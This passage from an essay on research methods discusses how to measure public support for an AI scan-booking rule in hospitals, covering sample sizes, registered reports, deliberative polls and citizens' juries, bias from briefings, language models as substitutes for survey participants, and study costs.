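| 60 | 700 |
| 100 | 480 |

With fewer than 32 stories, even a million readers would not be enough, because the choice of stories alone creates too much uncertainty. With 60 stories, the study needs about 700 people per country. It recruits 1,200 because about a fifth may fail attention checks, and weighting the rest to match the population loses some precision.

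The value of *τ* is a guess that a pilot study should check. If support varied by 15 points from story to story instead of 10, the study would need about 136 stories with the same number of people. The variation could also help the hospital refine the default. With average support of 55% and a *τ* of 0.10, the default would fall short of a majority in about three stories out of ten. If those stories had something in common, such as a patient in severe pain, the hospital could write an exception.

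Before collecting data, the researchers commit to a rule for interpreting each country's results. The results support the default if the whole 95% confidence interval is above 50%. They count against it if the whole interval is below 55%, or if more than a third of people say a machine should not decide. The interval is about 7 points wide, so it can't be both entirely above 50% and entirely below 55%. If it is neither, the hospital keeps its present rule.

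The second round tests whether support lasts. If about 700 people per country return, the study could detect a one-way shift of about 3 points even if a fifth of all answers changed. If support fell below half, that would also count against the default.

### Letting opponents design the test

Laboratories in different countries would run the same study as a single registered report, as Bago and colleagues did with the trolley problem. The published reviews of their plan show how this process can improve a study before it begins. The editors of Nature Human Behaviour told the team to base its sample size on the smallest effect that would matter to the theory, not on effects from earlier studies. They also asked for more scenarios after a reviewer objected that all eight were versions of the trolley problem. If the team later withdrew the study, it had to let the journal publish a short summary,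 so it could not quietly drop an unwelcome result.

Researchers with conflicting predictions should also run adversarial collaborations, in which they agree in advance on the materials and on which result would prove each side wrong. This would have helped in the dispute over whether self-driving cars should consider age. The Moral Machine team objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's equal-treatment option only after the experiment was over. If the two groups had written that option together, they could have argued about the result instead.

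For the scan study, one team might expect most people to reject a machine's decision, and another might expect them to accept it. A third team could analyse the data with the four answers relabelled A to D, so that its members wouldn't know which analysis choices favoured which prediction. Each laboratory should also collect a small batch of answers in a second country. Otherwise, an apparent difference between countries could be due to how the laboratories ran the study.

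### What deliberation adds

A survey records what people think after reading a few sentences. In a deliberative poll, people answer the same questions before and after a weekend or so of briefings, small-group discussion and questions to experts. In a citizens' jury, a smaller group of a few dozen people goes through a similar process and writes recommendations. For the scan study, deliberation could show whether people who have heard from someone passed over several times still favour the patient who would benefit most.

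In one of the largest examples, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend in October 2023 discussing proposals for how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*). They received written and video briefings with arguments for and against each proposal. Another 1,108 people answered the same surveys without taking part in the discussions.

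Among the American participants, opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose from 36% to 52% after deliberation. The average rating of that proposal fell by 0.97 points, but it also fell by about 0.37 points in the control group. Without a control group, the whole change would have seemed to come from deliberation. Across 36 proposals and four countries, the change in participants' views differed significantly from the change in the control group's views in 30 of 144 comparisons, compared with about seven expected by chance alone.

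Chang and colleagues conclude that the results apply to each country's general population. That is too strong, because the participants came from panels that anyone can join, and only 9.4% of the people first interviewed went on to deliberate. Random invitations don't solve this problem by themselves. The organisers of an Australian jury on AI in health care wrote to 6,000 households, just over 100 replied, and 30 people took part, according to Pulse+IT's *AI.Care 2023*.

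Juries are better at finding new answers than at measuring how many people support an existing one. The jurors in *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* considered under which circumstances, "if any", AI should detect or diagnose disease, so they could reject it altogether. A 24-person Irish jury met from September to December 2024 and asked for strong regulation of AI in health care, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Sixty randomly selected Belgians produced the nine broad messages in the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* combined a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland with an assembly of 40, which made 20 proposals, including some on human control.

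Another forum suggests an answer that the scan study leaves out. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 event at which 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf. They were cautious about agents doing medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the final step. Some people who say a machine should not decide about scans might likewise accept it if a nurse approved each booking. A jury should therefore meet before the researchers fix the list of answers.

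### Do the briefings steer the result?

Organisers choose what participants learn, so critics can object that a deliberation measures how persuasive the briefing was. A British project on self-driving cars shows that this can be a serious problem. A 2024 law requires these cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), 84 people attended six workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. They watched a video, questioned an expert, saw casualty figures and discussed driving scenarios. Before and after the workshops, they said whether they thought "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark.

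| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 37.9% | 72.6% |
| Not sure | 44.8% | 16.7% |
| No | 17.2% | 10.7% |

Most of the new support seems to have come from people who had been unsure. But the organisers had shown participants a chart that placed "careful and competent" drivers well above average ones. The researchers acknowledge that the chart appeared to raise confidence and may have won more support than the phrase alone would have. Many participants had found the phrase vague, so the chart may have shown them what they were voting for. There was no control group, and every workshop used the chart, so its effect is unknown. This matters because the government plans to use the findings in its official safety principles, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026).

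Funding raises a similar concern. Meta helped to run the 2023 forum on chatbots and chose the four countries. After the forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact was 4 to 9 percentage points higher in each country. An advisory committee had vetted the briefings, and the participants chose which questions to put to competing experts. At the 2025 forum, which Meta and five other companies supported, academics and civil society groups checked the materials. These safeguards make crude bias less likely, but another fair briefing might still have led to a different result.

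Researchers can test directly whether the result depends on who wrote the briefing. In the scan study, the two rival teams would each write one, and the organisers would randomly assign small groups to one or the other. If groups given different briefings reached very different views, the result would depend on the writer.

At the turnout of the 2023 forum, the study would have about 115 deliberators per country, or about 700 in all. The people in a small group influence one another, so they provide less information than the same number of separate people. The usual correction divides the sample by:

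1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is how alike its members' answers are. With groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.05, the correction is 1.45, so 700 people provide about as much information as 480 independent respondents. The study could then detect a gap of about 13 points between the two briefings. It could not rule out a modest effect, but it would detect an effect half as large as the change in the British workshops.

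Estimates from deliberation in a single place can be much less precise. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers an October 2025 event about AI that makes decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The event had 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and each sample had a control group. With 52 people, the margin of error for a percentage is about 14 points either way, even before any correction for group discussion.

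### Can language models stand in for people?

A language model can answer thousands of questions in an hour while playing a retired teacher or a student in Lagos. That would make large studies very cheap if its answers were like those of real people.

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, propose a method for repeating human studies with AI agents. They treat the task as a translation, because researchers have to replace each part of the original study with something different:

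| Human study | Study with AI agents |
|---|---|
| A person's knowledge and experience | The language model |
| The individual participant | An agent with a persona and a memory |
| Group discussion | Rules for who speaks, when and to whom |
| The experimental procedure | A programmed sequence of tasks |

The researchers first identify what the original study measured and how. They then build a counterpart for each element, justify every choice, and repeat the study with different choices to see whether the result holds. Deck and colleagues warn against "translation hacking", which means adjusting these choices until the agents give the desired answer.

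The method was tested on an older experiment in which groups of five students chose a rule for distributing income without knowing how well off they would be. Of 34 student groups, 23 chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, as did 29 of 33 groups of AI agents. This looks like a fairly successful replication, though the agents agreed with one another more than the students had.

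But the result depended on the choice of model and language, which had no equivalent in the original. With American models, 21 of 33 groups chose that rule and 4 chose to make the worst-off person as rich as possible. With Chinese models, the figures were 15 and 14. When the researchers wrote the agents' personas in English, 30 of 34 groups chose the most popular rule, compared with 17 in Spanish. Running more groups with one model would not remove this uncertainty.

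Other tests give reasons for caution. Deck and colleagues describe a project by Cui and others that used language models to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. A claim that people apply different rules to humans and robots depends on an interaction, the kind of result the models reproduced less reliably. Some of the published results may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the models seem more accurate than they would be on a new question.

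The most direct comparison they cite with human moral judgments is a 2025 paper by Grizzard and others, *ChatGPT does not replicate human moral judgments*. Its subtitle stresses the need for measures other than correlation. Suppose people give three acts 20, 30 and 40 points of blame, and a model gives them 50, 60 and 70. The correlation is perfect, but every answer is 30 points too high. The model's answers could be used to rank the acts, but not to tell whether most people think any of them is seriously wrong.

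For the scan study, the researchers could use models to look for ambiguous sentences and translation mistakes before paying for participants. They could also publish a model's predictions before collecting the human answers, so that the study would test the model too. Adjusting the results with those predictions would save little. If the predictions correlated at 0.3 with people's answers, the adjustment could reduce the number of participants needed by at most 9%.

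A different approach keeps real people involved. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) propose that AI agents deliberate on behalf of individual users, who often lack the time to do it themselves. Researchers could then ask each user whether the agent had represented them well. But the user would not have heard the arguments or had a chance to change their mind, which is much of the reason for deliberating. In *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, people still deliberate, and the researchers test whether an AI-assisted moderator can produce some of the effects of face-to-face events. If it can, large deliberations would become more practical without replacing the participants.

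### What it would cost

The prices below are rough assumptions, not quotations from survey companies.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, testing and translating stories | 60 × $1,000 | $60,000 |
| First round | 7,200 people × $40 | $288,000 |
| Second round | 5,000 people × $25 | $125,000 |
| Deliberation | 700 people × $400 | $280,000 |
| Staff | 6 laboratories × $50,000 | $300,000 |
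| Total | | $1,053,000 |

Extra stories are the best value. Increasing the number from 40 to 60 costs $20,000. With only 40, the study would need about 1,500 more recruits per country, at a total cost of roughly $350,000.

Representative samples are slow as well as expensive. A panel that anyone can join might charge $4 per person and finish within days, while a probability sample could take months, especially where interviewers have to visit people at home. By then, the program may have changed. The researchers could run the same questionnaire on both kinds of sample once, measure the difference in answers, and use the cheaper panel for later updates. This works only while the difference stays about the same, so they would have to check it every few years.

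More realistic studies also give researchers less control. The hospital could try the two booking rules in alternate months and compare complaints, missed appointments and how often staff overrule the program. But patients rarely learn that someone else got an earlier appointment, so a lack of complaints would not show that they approve of the rule. The hospital therefore needs the trial to see how the program affects real patients, and the stories to get opinions from people who have been told about both patients. It should also repeat the questions once the program is familiar, because some participants in the British workshops expected to want much less proof of safety after self-driving cars had been in use for a while.

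Researchers can make many of these improvements now, for little money. They can write more stories, add answers that reject both options, register in advance the smallest difference that matters, and invite some participants back a month later. Rival teams can agree on wording over a few video calls.

Probability samples in several countries, deliberation with control groups, and surveys repeated over ten years are too expensive for most psychology departments. Later deliberations have reached countries that most experiments missed. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one with around 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and about 1,000 controls. Companies can afford events of this size, but they have an interest in which questions people discuss. Public funding would let researchers ask whether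 a machine should have the job at all, even when the answer might keep a company from selling a product.
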